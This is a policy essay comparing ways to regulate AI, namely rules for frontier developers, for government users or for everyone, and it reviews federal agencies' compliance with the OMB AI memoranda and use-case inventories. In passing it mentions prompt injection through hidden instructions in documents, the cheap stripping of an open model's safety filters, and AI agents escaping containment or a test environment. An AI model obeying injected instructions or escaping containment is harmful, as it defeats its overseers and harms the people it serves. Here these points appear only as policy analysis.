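Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year developing AI. It uses 5 × 10^24 computing operations to train a small model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. That is half the European AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's revoked executive order. For two months, only the company's own engineers use the model. Then a benefits agency buys access and uses it to decide which claims to investigate.

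A model-based law with either threshold would never apply. A use-based law would apply after two months, when the agency starts using the model on claims. It would require the agency to check whether the model treats claimants fairly, but the hacking ability would probably go unnoticed. An entity-based law would cover the company from the beginning, including the two months of internal use, but it wouldn't make the agency give claimants an appeal.

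The example in the last row of the table shows what a spending threshold can miss. A smaller company that spends $300 million a year trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Situation | Model-based (10^26 operations) | Use-based (benefits decisions) | Entity-based ($1 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company uses its small model internally | Not covered | Not covered | Company covered |
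| Benefits agency uses the same model on claims | Not covered | Agency covered | Company covered |
| Smaller company trains a large model | Model covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid that would cover the smaller company. The law would cover any developer that had trained at least one model above a computing threshold, but its duties would apply to the whole company. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, though it brings back the problem of what to count.

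### A few companies or thousands of uses

Nothing so far shows that developers should be regulated *first*. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier regulation to be one part of a broader policy and also called for urgent action on the risks of existing AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan come closer to a developer-first view, writing that, at the frontier, "use-based regulation should not be the first resort".

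The best argument for regulating frontier developers first is that a regulator with few experts should put them where each one can prevent the most harm. The United States has at most about ten frontier developers, while federal agencies have thousands of uses for AI. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. Even if ten companies each did two runs a year, the regulator would have only 20 to watch.

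A developer can also protect many users with one fix. Suppose attackers can hijack a model by hiding instructions in a document it reads. An agency can screen the documents it receives, but the developer can make the model harder to hijack, which helps every agency, bank and hospital that uses it.

However, comparing 20 training runs with thousands of agency uses understates the work of overseeing developers. Companies now produce new models often, and much of the risk comes from internal use between training runs. Examining one of these companies properly would take far more skilled work than checking an agency's chatbot. Agencies also have their own AI officers, who can review routine uses without taking anyone away from frontier testing. The argument is strongest for the few specialists who can test for bioweapons knowledge or deception, but it's a weak reason to leave an agency's appeals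 process unregulated.

The government may not have enough of those specialists even for ten companies. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball proposes that the government license private auditors, who could pay more than a public agency and buy computing power faster. They would begin by checking whether each company follows its own safety plan. Ball concedes that companies would be writing the rules for their own inspection, but argues that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones. That may be right for now, but a company with a weak plan could easily pass its audit.

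Other critics think oversight of this kind is too blunt. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that AI has several layers, and that many proposals look much less precise when the layers are considered separately. But rules for developers may do less economic damage than they seem to. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which discusses British policy, predicts that most of the gains from AI will come from applying it rather than developing it.

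### When the few become many

Supervision stays economical only if the number of dangerous developers stays small. For years, regulators could identify the leaders by their enormous training runs and roughly predict what the next models would do. Caputo (2025) warns that this is becoming less reliable as companies find other ways to improve models. Ball expects that abilities that take huge computing resources to train today, including Mythos's, will take far less within six to 18 months. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), computing thresholds also rely on self-reported figures, and developers can get around the thresholds by fine-tuning or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

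A spending threshold works better for the companies at the frontier, which will probably still spend the most, but it doesn't cover a company that spends less to reach the same ability a year later. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat this as a serious objection. They reply that rules for the leaders would still be necessary because new dangers would appear there first. To address the dangers from other developers, they suggest making infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier AI. They also mention strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that the limits would work without international cooperation. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone behind the frontier.

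So rules for developers can gain time, and how much depends on how quickly others catch up. A similarly capable open-source model appeared about two years after GPT-3. If Ball is right about costs, the delay will be shorter now.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the problem worse. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's models for less than $200. The comparison with banks doesn't hold here, because a developer can't correct a model once it has been downloaded, just as a manufacturer can't correct a drug that has left the factory. This is a reason to test such models before publication, which a rule for developers can require, though testing comes too late for models already in circulation. Anderljung and Korinek accept that regulators may have to concentrate on use if small open models come to dominate. But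 the users they would worry about most are criminals and terrorists, so this does little to support regulating government users first.

Foreign developers are even harder to regulate. An American law can set conditions for selling a model in the United States, but American inspectors can't inspect a laboratory in Beijing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests letting companies buy the most advanced chips only if they accept oversight. This would give the United States some leverage, though smuggling weakens it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recounts that the American government has already turned to trade and sanctions tools over conduct that it says involved smuggled chips and fraudulent access to models.

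American AI companies are racing each other as well as China. MacCarthy and Beier describe a prisoner's dilemma in which any company that slows down alone risks a permanent loss to its rivals. A law that bound all American developers at once would remove part of that pressure. The pressure from China would remain, so people who object that rules would only hold American companies back are partly right.

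Diplomacy can also hinder regulation. Britain could regulate American models, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* says the Trump administration might treat this as overreach.

### What a government customer does with a model

Even a perfect law on developers would leave a large gap, because a developer can't foresee everything a government customer will do. Anderljung and colleagues concede that whether a model's action is harmful "may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". In O'Keefe's crime-search example, the model might only summarize records and compare names, as it does for thousands of businesses. The abuse would be the department's choice of whose records to search. If the department ran the model on its own secure computers, the developer might not see the requests.

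A developer could forbid certain uses in its contract, but a powerful customer may refuse the terms. Anthropic and the Department of War clashed over such restrictions, as Ball discussed in an interview with Mounk. It would also be odd to rely on a private company to decide which government surveillance is acceptable.

The usual reply is to regulate both. Anderljung and Korinek point to aviation, where the regulator approves new aircraft and also decides who may fly them and how airlines must maintain them. This is sensible, but anyone who accepts it can no longer argue that rules for developers could replace rules for the state.

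A draft statute by Ball shows how easily a law that regulates developers first can omit rules for government users. It would set national rules for developers and preserve the states' authority over uses and deployments. That could work well for a bank or a hospital. But American states generally can't regulate how federal agencies do their work, so the federal government's own use of AI would still depend on other federal law and on whatever instructions the executive gave itself.

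## Views that reject the choice

Some writers would not put either government users or frontier developers first. Some would apply the same law to anyone who causes harm with AI, while others would build the government's expertise before it writes heavy rules for anyone. Ball has proposed letting private bodies do much of the regulating. All three approaches still need people who can test AI systems and investigate what goes wrong, and there are too few of them.

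### The same law for everyone

Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Shaping the AI Revolution*, advises federal policymakers to "Prioritize Regulating Conduct, Not Models". He wrote the brief, with Ball's help, for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center in Virginia. He argues that technology changes faster than ideas about what should be illegal. A law against fraud doesn't need rewriting when fraudsters start using AI. He cites the Federal Communications Commission's ruling that an existing robocall statute covers AI-generated voices.

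In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a fuller case for relying on general law. He values it because it applies to "all persons, politically favored or not", whereas lobbyists can shape a law about one technology. In one of his examples, courts mostly handled early elevator accidents under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, but legislatures added special rules anyway. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed elevator operators, though only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson thinks this law must have pleased the operators' union.

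He argues that old law can handle AI just as well. ChatGPT once generated a false claim that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law has never required a human author, and a Georgia court applied it in 1983 to a phone book that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same logic, a chatbot's developer would be liable if bad design caused the falsehood, or if the company learned of it and kept publishing it.

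Liability for a crash is harder to assign when nobody can tell which part of a self-driving system failed. Dickinson lists several options for courts, including making the manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, or presuming carelessness and letting the manufacturer disprove it. He also mentions a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and AI systems doing the same task. If humans drive 90 percent of all miles and cause four crashes per million miles, while AI drives the rest and causes one, the average weighted by miles is 3.7. A self-driving car that causes two crashes per million miles would pass. Once AI drives 90 percent of the miles, the average falls to 1.3 and the same car would fail, so the standard would get stricter without a new statute.

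### One false match, two defendants

The drugstore chain Rite Aid shows how this works for a company. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The software falsely matched innocent customers to people on its list, and employees accused them of wrongdoing. The FTC was able to act without an AI law. It relied partly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and in December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for five years, as Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains.

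If a city police department ran the same software on street cameras, an officer might stop an innocent shopper because of a false match. Different law would apply to the same mistake. A ban on unfair commercial practices is a poor fit for a police patrol. The shopper could claim an unreasonable seizure under the Constitution, which Rite Aid's customers generally couldn't do against a private company. But the officer might have immunity, and so might the city if the shopper brought an ordinary injury claim. In some states, a public body's immunity depends on whether it has liability insurance. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that even a government that gives up its immunity may not change its behavior much, because officials respond more to political pressure than to damages.

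So existing law may forbid both defendants from doing the same thing and still give the victim a much better chance against one of them. Dickinson's main examples all involve private businesses, namely chatbot developers, carmakers and online sellers. Legislators would first have to reduce the government's immunity to make the law treat everyone equally. That would be a government-first reform, although it would reach far beyond AI.

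Existing law also tends to act after the harm, which is a serious weakness when AI can cause a lot of harm quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law dealt only with misuse, the police would have to investigate every case, while the developer would have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. Lawsuits also cannot undo some harms, such as an epidemic.

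Supporters of general law can reply that waiting has value too. The International Center for Law & Economics would apply existing statutes while collecting evidence, because a bad rule may do irreversible harm. Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special penalties for AI would discourage people from using it and favor rich companies over start-ups. These are good reasons to avoid a new statute for each way of using AI to break an old law, but they are weaker where a single failure could kill many people.

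Even if a law covers governments and companies equally, an enforcer with enough staff for one case has to choose a defendant. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that state attorneys general and courts may lack the expertise for complex AI disputes. The FTC can pursue a drugstore chain far more easily than a police department, so a neutral law would probably bind companies first in practice. Most of those companies would be users of AI rather than frontier developers.

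Regulating use can also protect developers. *Free to Build* (2026) describes how a White House order, the House's Great American AI Act draft and a rewritten state bill all moved that June toward regulating use and leaving development to companies. The House draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating model development, which is a choice about which group to regulate, even if its supporters describe it as a choice about conduct.

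To enforce existing law, Mittelsteadt wants more staff, tools for tracing harmful content back to the model that made it, and a list of each agency's powers over AI. A 2020 executive order had already required agencies to identify those powers, but only 12 percent complied. He blames this on President Trump signing the order weeks before leaving office and on the failure to put anyone in charge.

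### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would make this kind of preparation the main policy. Both work at LawAI. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare the government to regulate competently if it has to. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI could cause a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to control its risks.
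3. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years.

If all four are true, rigid rules written today would probably be wrong, but a government that waits for certainty would start preparing too late. ICLE also wants to preserve options, mainly by not regulating yet. Winter and Bullock add that options are of little use to a government that lacks the staff or information to act on them.

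Most of what they would secure now is information and expertise:

| Measure | What the government would gain | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Test results and details of security | Frontier developers |
| Public transparency | Safety plans that outsiders can examine | Frontier developers |
| Audits | Evidence that the plans are adequate and companies follow them | Frontier developers and auditors |
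| Whistleblower protection | Warnings about serious dangers, even where no law forbids them | AI companies, as employers |
| Model testing | Knowledge of dangerous abilities and practice at finding them | CAISI, with more money and a mandate in statute |
| Security standards | Less chance of a foreign power stealing model weights | Developers, voluntarily or as a condition of federal contracts |
| Hiring | Experts on staff and a reserve to call on in emergencies | Federal agencies |

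The burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

They would also make later rules easier to change. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold looked sensible in mid-2024. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than a legislature. For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock oppose preempting state laws before Congress has a replacement. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a ban on state rules might leave nothing in their place for years.

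The plan is "radical" because of how much it asks governments to spend. Winter and Bullock would have them devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparation, because they argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify it. That may be true of money, but an expert hired for one job can't also do another, and a Congress that passes 27 laws a year has limited time.

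The plan also contains much less about limiting the government than about informing it. Winter and Bullock take the danger of abuse seriously and deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They suggest a law that would let officials use only law-following AI, though O'Keefe now doubts this would be enough.

Nearly all the other new duties in the plan fall on developers. LawAI reported that its head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory incident reporting at a 2026 discussion it helped host on AI agents that had escaped containment. In practice, this position looks like a light version of developer-first regulation. Winter and Bullock argue that being good at safety testing gives a government little extra power to abuse. That seems right, but they would still need to say which matters more if CAISI had to choose between testing a new frontier model and building a test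 of whether government AI follows the law.

### Can a government oversee AI it barely uses?

Ball asks how anyone could govern the internet without using it. Some people worried about catastrophic risk make a broader argument about an "adoption gap" between government and the private sector. If companies use AI to work much faster and regulators do not, officials may be unable to read all the companies' reports or notice when someone evades a rule. Agencies without their own expertise would also depend on vendors for advice about the vendors' products. If a crisis forced the government to catch up, it might install powerful systems in a hurry, with little testing.

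The government did start slowly. In a late-2024 survey of 839 technology decision-makers in the public sector, broadly defined, only 12 percent said their organization had adopted generative AI. Thierer (2025) told a House committee in *Adam Thierer Congressional Testimony* that federal progress was "still slow". The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and about 80 percent of that goes to running existing systems, many of them outdated. Adoption was also uneven. By August 2023 the Defense Department accounted for 82 percent of the money committed in federal AI contracts, so the agencies that might regulate AI were among those with less experience buying it.

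This is an argument against government-first rules that make AI very hard for agencies to use. It doesn't show that agencies should have no rules, because a cautious official may be more willing to use a tool when its limits are clear. Thierer also sees a drawback to developer rules, since he expects a patchwork of state laws to raise vendors' costs and leave agencies with fewer products to choose from.

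A government does not need to use AI widely to oversee it. A benefits office that uses a chatbot learns little about whether a model can help design a pathogen, and CAISI can learn to test for that without the office's help. The oversight argument for adopting AI is much stronger for regulators themselves. If money for adoption is short, it should probably go first to testers, auditors and investigators. Using AI in policing or prosecutions would help oversight far less and would add to the coercive power that supporters of government-first rules want to limit.

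### Private regulators with public licenses

Ball doubts that Congress would pay for a good AI regulator even if both parties wanted one. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often had bipartisan support, yet the bureau lacked money and used outdated computers. He also expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby a central regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

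He also objects to leaving the problem to tort law, which lets victims sue for damages when someone wrongs them, because juries with no special knowledge could end up setting the first standards for AI. He compares frontier models to telephones and electricity, whose providers generally don't pay when a customer uses the service to commit a crime. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone can't plan a crime, but he is right that a developer can't reasonably pay for everything people do with a general-purpose tool.

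His alternative is a voluntary bargain:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private regulators that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer chooses one of these regulators and asks for certification. The regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. While certified, the developer is protected from tort suits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.
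4. The developer loses that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private regulator can also withdraw it if the developer stops meeting the standards.
5. The commission regularly audits the private regulators and decides whether to renew their licenses. It can revoke a license if, for example, a regulator ignores violations.

Suppose a scammer uses a certified model to empty a retiree's bank account. The retiree can sue the scammer, but can't sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. If the model instead escaped from the developer's test environment and stole the money, the retiree could sue the developer as usual, because nobody else misused the model. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still apply.

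Ball wants several private regulators to compete, to keep costs down and to find better methods, such as using AI to write tests and monitor companies. Developers might then choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, if the commission revokes a regulator's license, every company it certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid a careless regulator. But with so few frontier developers, one regulator might certify most of them, and the commission could hesitate to expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

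The bargain also works only if developers fear being sued. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a "carrot" for taking precautions. According to The Fulcrum, a 2026 federal policy framework says developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If Congress adopted that position without conditions, developers would have little reason to accept Ball's audits.

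In its full form, the protection would cover a mass-casualty attack by a user as well as a small theft, unless the developer's conduct was bad enough to lose it. Ball suggests legislators could limit it to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above that, courts could presume the developer had been careful but let victims prove otherwise. This version seems better suited to catastrophes, though it gives developers less reason to join.

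Ball's plan contains no rules for government users, and it could leave the people those users harm worse off. If a benefits agency misused a certified model and wrongly cut off someone's payments, the developer could claim the plan's protection from tort suits, and the agency might claim its existing immunity. A legislature that adopted the plan would therefore have more reason to regulate agencies at the same time, or at least to deny developers that protection when a government misuses their models.

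Private regulators would not remove the need for public experts either. Winter and Bullock like the basic idea, which several state bills have tried to put into law, but point out that a capable government office would still have to license and supervise the regulators. The regulators would also compete with that office for staff. If they hired away CAISI's evaluators, inspections of developers might improve while agencies lost the people who help them test what they buy.

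## Do governments follow rules for their own AI? The OMB memoranda and use-case inventories

The case for regulating government use first assumes that agencies would obey the rules. American agencies have had rules about their own AI since December 2020, so there is some evidence of whether they do. They have become much better at listing how they use AI, but they have been far worse at showing that they apply the required safeguards to the uses most likely to hurt someone.

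### From Executive Order 13960 to M-25-21

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in the last weeks of his first term. It set out nine principles for federal AI, including that it be "accurate, reliable, and effective", and told agencies to list their AI uses each year. No president has rescinded it. Congress then passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to write guidance for agencies. OMB still had not done so by 2022, so Congress repeated the requirement in the Advancing American AI Act, which also made the yearly list a legal duty.

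Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace what happened next. In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper describing protections such as notice that an automated system is in use and a human to appeal to. A year later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told OMB to make many of these protections binding on agencies. OMB did so in March 2024 with a memorandum called M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply a set of minimum practices, such as testing, to any AI that affected people's rights or safety. Otherwise they had to stop using it. (Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so the article is partly an insider's account.)

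Vought replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025, but Friedler and Selbst found "a surprising degree of continuity" between the two memos. The new one is about a third shorter, but it keeps the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public lists, most of the minimum practices and the duty to stop using AI that doesn't follow them. They think any large bureaucracy needs a document like this, because an official can't do much with a principle such as "accountable" until someone turns it into tasks.

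The cuts mostly affected individuals. M-25-21 dropped M-24-10's requirements that agencies notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions and maintain ways to opt out. It also dropped the words "equity" and "bias" and the presumption that AI used in elections or education needs extra safeguards. It still provides for appeals, but people who never learn that AI affected a decision are less likely to appeal.

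### The procedure in M-25-21

M-25-21 uses a broad definition of AI. It covers even a simple statistical formula, such as one the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate which patients are at risk, but not software that only follows rules written by people. The memo excludes national security systems, most basic and applied research, and AI that an agency is examining as a regulator. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. The Pentagon must apply those practices to its ordinary AI, such as a hiring tool, but does not have to list individual uses.

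The high-impact test depends on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Vought lists 15 categories that agencies should presume to be high-impact. They include forecasting crime, tracking private vehicles, assessing asylum seekers, controlling the movement of dangerous robots and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to its chief AI officer why a tool does not meet the definition. It must also publish a summary of the reasons, unless the law prevents it.

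The presumption that listed uses are high-impact is weaker than it seems, because the list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency can therefore use one argument, that its tool is not a principal basis for a decision, against both the presumption and the definition of high-impact AI. Human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool, because Vought states that AI can be high-impact with or without it.

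High-impact AI then needs seven minimum practices, some much firmer than others:

| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for realistic conditions and plan how to reduce risks | Little |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; get a review from someone in the agency who didn't develop the tool; have an official sign for the risk | Updates "as appropriate" |
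| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in how the tool performs | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output | Agency sets the schedule |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and build in a fail-safe | Fail-safe "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "Where appropriate" |

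A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, requires contracts to ensure that high-impact tools comply with these practices.

A pilot is exempt from the practices if it is small and short, the chief AI officer approves it, and people can opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year.

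Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, considers this waiver standard more permissive than the Biden administration's. That seems mistaken, since FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) attributes the same wording to the March 2024 memo. Langevin's claim that the pilot exemption is new is better supported.

Without an exemption, an agency had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices or safely stop using the tool. M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that does neither.

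### A hiring tool takes the test

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained how it would apply the test to recruitment. Suppose 800 people apply for a job, and an AI tool reads their résumés and proposes which applicants lack the minimum qualifications. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the agency would reason roughly as follows:

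1. Screening applicants is on the presumed list, so the agency starts by presuming that the tool is high-impact.
2. It then asks what really justifies each rejection. If an official checks the applicant's own documents and would reach the same result from them, the official's judgment is the basis, and the tool is typically not high-impact. If officials merely approve the tool's answers, the tool is a principal basis even though a human signed the form.
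3. If the agency decides that the tool is not high-impact, it documents this for the chief AI officer. Older hiring rules still apply, including those on veterans' preference and disabled applicants, but the seven practices do not.
4. If the tool is high-impact, the agency applies all seven practices or asks for a waiver.

This standard is sensible, but an agency would struggle to meet it and still save much time. An official who spent five minutes on each application would need about 67 hours. Glancing at the tool's summary for 30 seconds each would take less than seven. An agency under pressure has an obvious reason to glance at the summaries and claim that it reviewed the applications properly. OPM also wants faster hiring. The average federal hire takes 87 days, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and the target is 80.

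OPM anticipates some of this. When a tool explains why a candidate is or isn't a good match, the official has to record an independent conclusion in the file, where an auditor could find it if one looked. OPM applies similar reasoning to tools that score and rank candidates, whose scores an official may find even harder to ignore.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but worried that a tool could strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. OPM's chief information officer thought the opposite error was more common, with "overly cautious" agencies treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but the views in it are not official OMB determinations, so each agency still decides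 for itself.

### How agencies compile the inventories

A use-case inventory is an agency's yearly public list of its AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) named 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents, that an agency could report collectively no matter how many offices had them. Nearly every other use needed its own row, whether it was in development, on trial, in full use or recently retired. High-impact uses always needed their own row.

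Agencies had to send their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026, after a government shutdown delayed the original schedule. OMB then posted a combined list on GitHub.

Agencies answer nine extra questions about safeguards, most of them multiple choice, but only for high-impact tools that are fully deployed. An agency can report that it tested a tool without publishing the test or its result. It may withhold a use case when the law allows secrecy, but OMB expressly forbids doing so to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment.

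The number of inventory entries is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. A chatbot available to 10,000 employees may take up one entry or none. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as separate uses, sometimes more than once.

### 3,611 uses and two growth rates

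The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Brookings counted 41 agencies with individual uses. The other 15 may have reported only common commercial tools, or no AI.

Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact. Nearly half of those, 215, were at Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system. Friedler told FedScoop that the department had published less about its safeguards than the year before. The safeguards may be the same, but the public can see less of them.

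Government Executive put growth in disclosed AI uses since 2024 at 105 percent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70 percent. The rates differ because Government Executive started from a 2024 total of 1,757 uses, while FedScoop's rate implies a total of about 2,130. Brookings' figures imply about the same total as FedScoop's, since it reported 351 riskier uses that made up 16.5 percent of the 2024 list. The smaller total is probably an early count from before every agency had reported, so 70 percent is the better figure.

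Even that overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came from broader reporting of research projects, with no major change in use. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51 percent, and some of that growth must also come from better reporting.

The inventories leave out much of the government's AI. The Pentagon, which dominated federal AI contracting in 2023, and the intelligence agencies do not report at all, and other agencies leave out their national security systems. Brookings notes that the lists also omit AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed across agencies. The gaps can be large even inside an agency that reports. In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active uses, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, according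 to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Who decides what is high-impact

Most AI uses kept their risk classification after the change of president. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight other uses gained the label. But nine of the 32 downgraded uses were for law enforcement at the Justice Department, and the 32 included software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to examine first. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies justified the change by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

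Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not", often for the same reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to establish. M-24-10 also used the phrase "principal basis" in its definition, but in 2024 agencies had to report AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings. That lower threshold would cover many tools that advise a human.

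Officials disagree about what the current wording means. M-25-21 refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have several. Within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) listed tools as high-impact while noting that their output was not the sole basis for a decision. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) classed tools as not high-impact whenever it thought their output was not "the" principal basis.

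One disputed case is ELITE, a tool that the data company Palantir supplies to DHS. FedScoop reported in January that the department said ELITE was not high-impact because it produced only "normalized address data". If officers use those addresses to decide where to look for someone, they could greatly affect the person who lives there.

### After the April 2026 deadline

In mid-April 2026, Brookings reported that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This doesn't prove that the safeguards themselves were missing, because an agency may have tested a tool without reporting it. Agencies also first published these inventories in January, when they still had two months to comply. But M-24-10 had set a December 2024 deadline for much the same practices, so agencies had already had a long time to prepare.

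Several agencies revised their lists around the new deadline. FedScoop found that some added details about their safeguards and some removed the high-impact label. Either change can be legitimate, but only the added details give the public more evidence that a tool is safe.

DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, posted no update until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new list with January's. DHS had generally filled in the missing sections on safeguards, but it had also made some odd changes:

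| Tool | Change | What DHS published |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity tool for travelers | No longer high-impact | No reason; earlier answers on safeguards deleted |
| Visa database search with face recognition | No longer high-impact | A reason: it works as an advanced search function |
| ICE's license plate reader | Moved from operational back to pilot | No reason; safeguard entries deleted |
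| ICE's live translation service | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed | Vendor, risks and safeguards, plus a start date of June 2025 |
| Airport security's "Answer Engine" | Raised to high-impact | Safeguards, but an appeal process "not applicable" |

Unless DHS published a justification elsewhere or had a legal reason not to, the first change appears to violate M-25-21, which requires a public justification for each such decision. The change to the license plate reader is also hard to explain, because the reader had been in operation since September 2025 and a pilot is supposed to be limited in scale and duration. The change was proper if ICE reduced the reader to a small trial, but if ICE changed only the label, it avoided the seven practices while continuing to record drivers' plates as before.

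ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One, the "Hurricane Score", had rated noncitizens from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to flee while their cases were pending. The other screened résumés and had lasted only a few months. The rule may have worked as intended, with ICE stopping what it could not justify, but Wirtschafter guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't been very useful.

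Agencies seem to use waivers rarely. In the fall of 2025, FedScoop found about 20 agencies' compliance plans, and no agency reported in its plan that it had approved a waiver. Four agencies said they had found no need for one. The others may not have needed one either, but agencies also have reasons to avoid waivers. With a waiver, an agency admits that a high-impact tool lacks a safeguard, and its chief AI officer has to renew the waiver every year. Deciding that the tool isn't high-impact requires only one explanation, which DHS did not always give.

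Under Biden, agencies could also ask OMB for more time. FedScoop reported that OMB gave DHS five short extensions for particular uses. An agency that needs three more months to finish testing should probably get them, with the new deadline made public. DHS took about three extra months in 2026 anyway, and the public could not tell which safeguards its tools had in the meantime.

### What the auditors found

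GAO's audits show that these problems began before M-25-21. In December 2023 GAO reported on 23 agencies' compliance with AI requirements such as preparing an inventory. Ten had met all their requirements, 12 had met only some, and one was exempt. Langevin cites another study from that year, whose researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that the main federal AI rules required, though some of the others may have happened without leaving a public record. The study also found that nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory even though they evidently used machine learning.

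The Small Business Administration published no AI use-case inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, and officials described the list as far from complete. For part of that time the agency ignored a statute as well as White House instructions, so a legal duty was not enough to get the list published.

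An inventory can also be wrong. GAO recommended that DHS verify what its offices submit, and DHS agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. ICE had used the translation service for about a year, including in immigration interviews, before the public list reflected that use.

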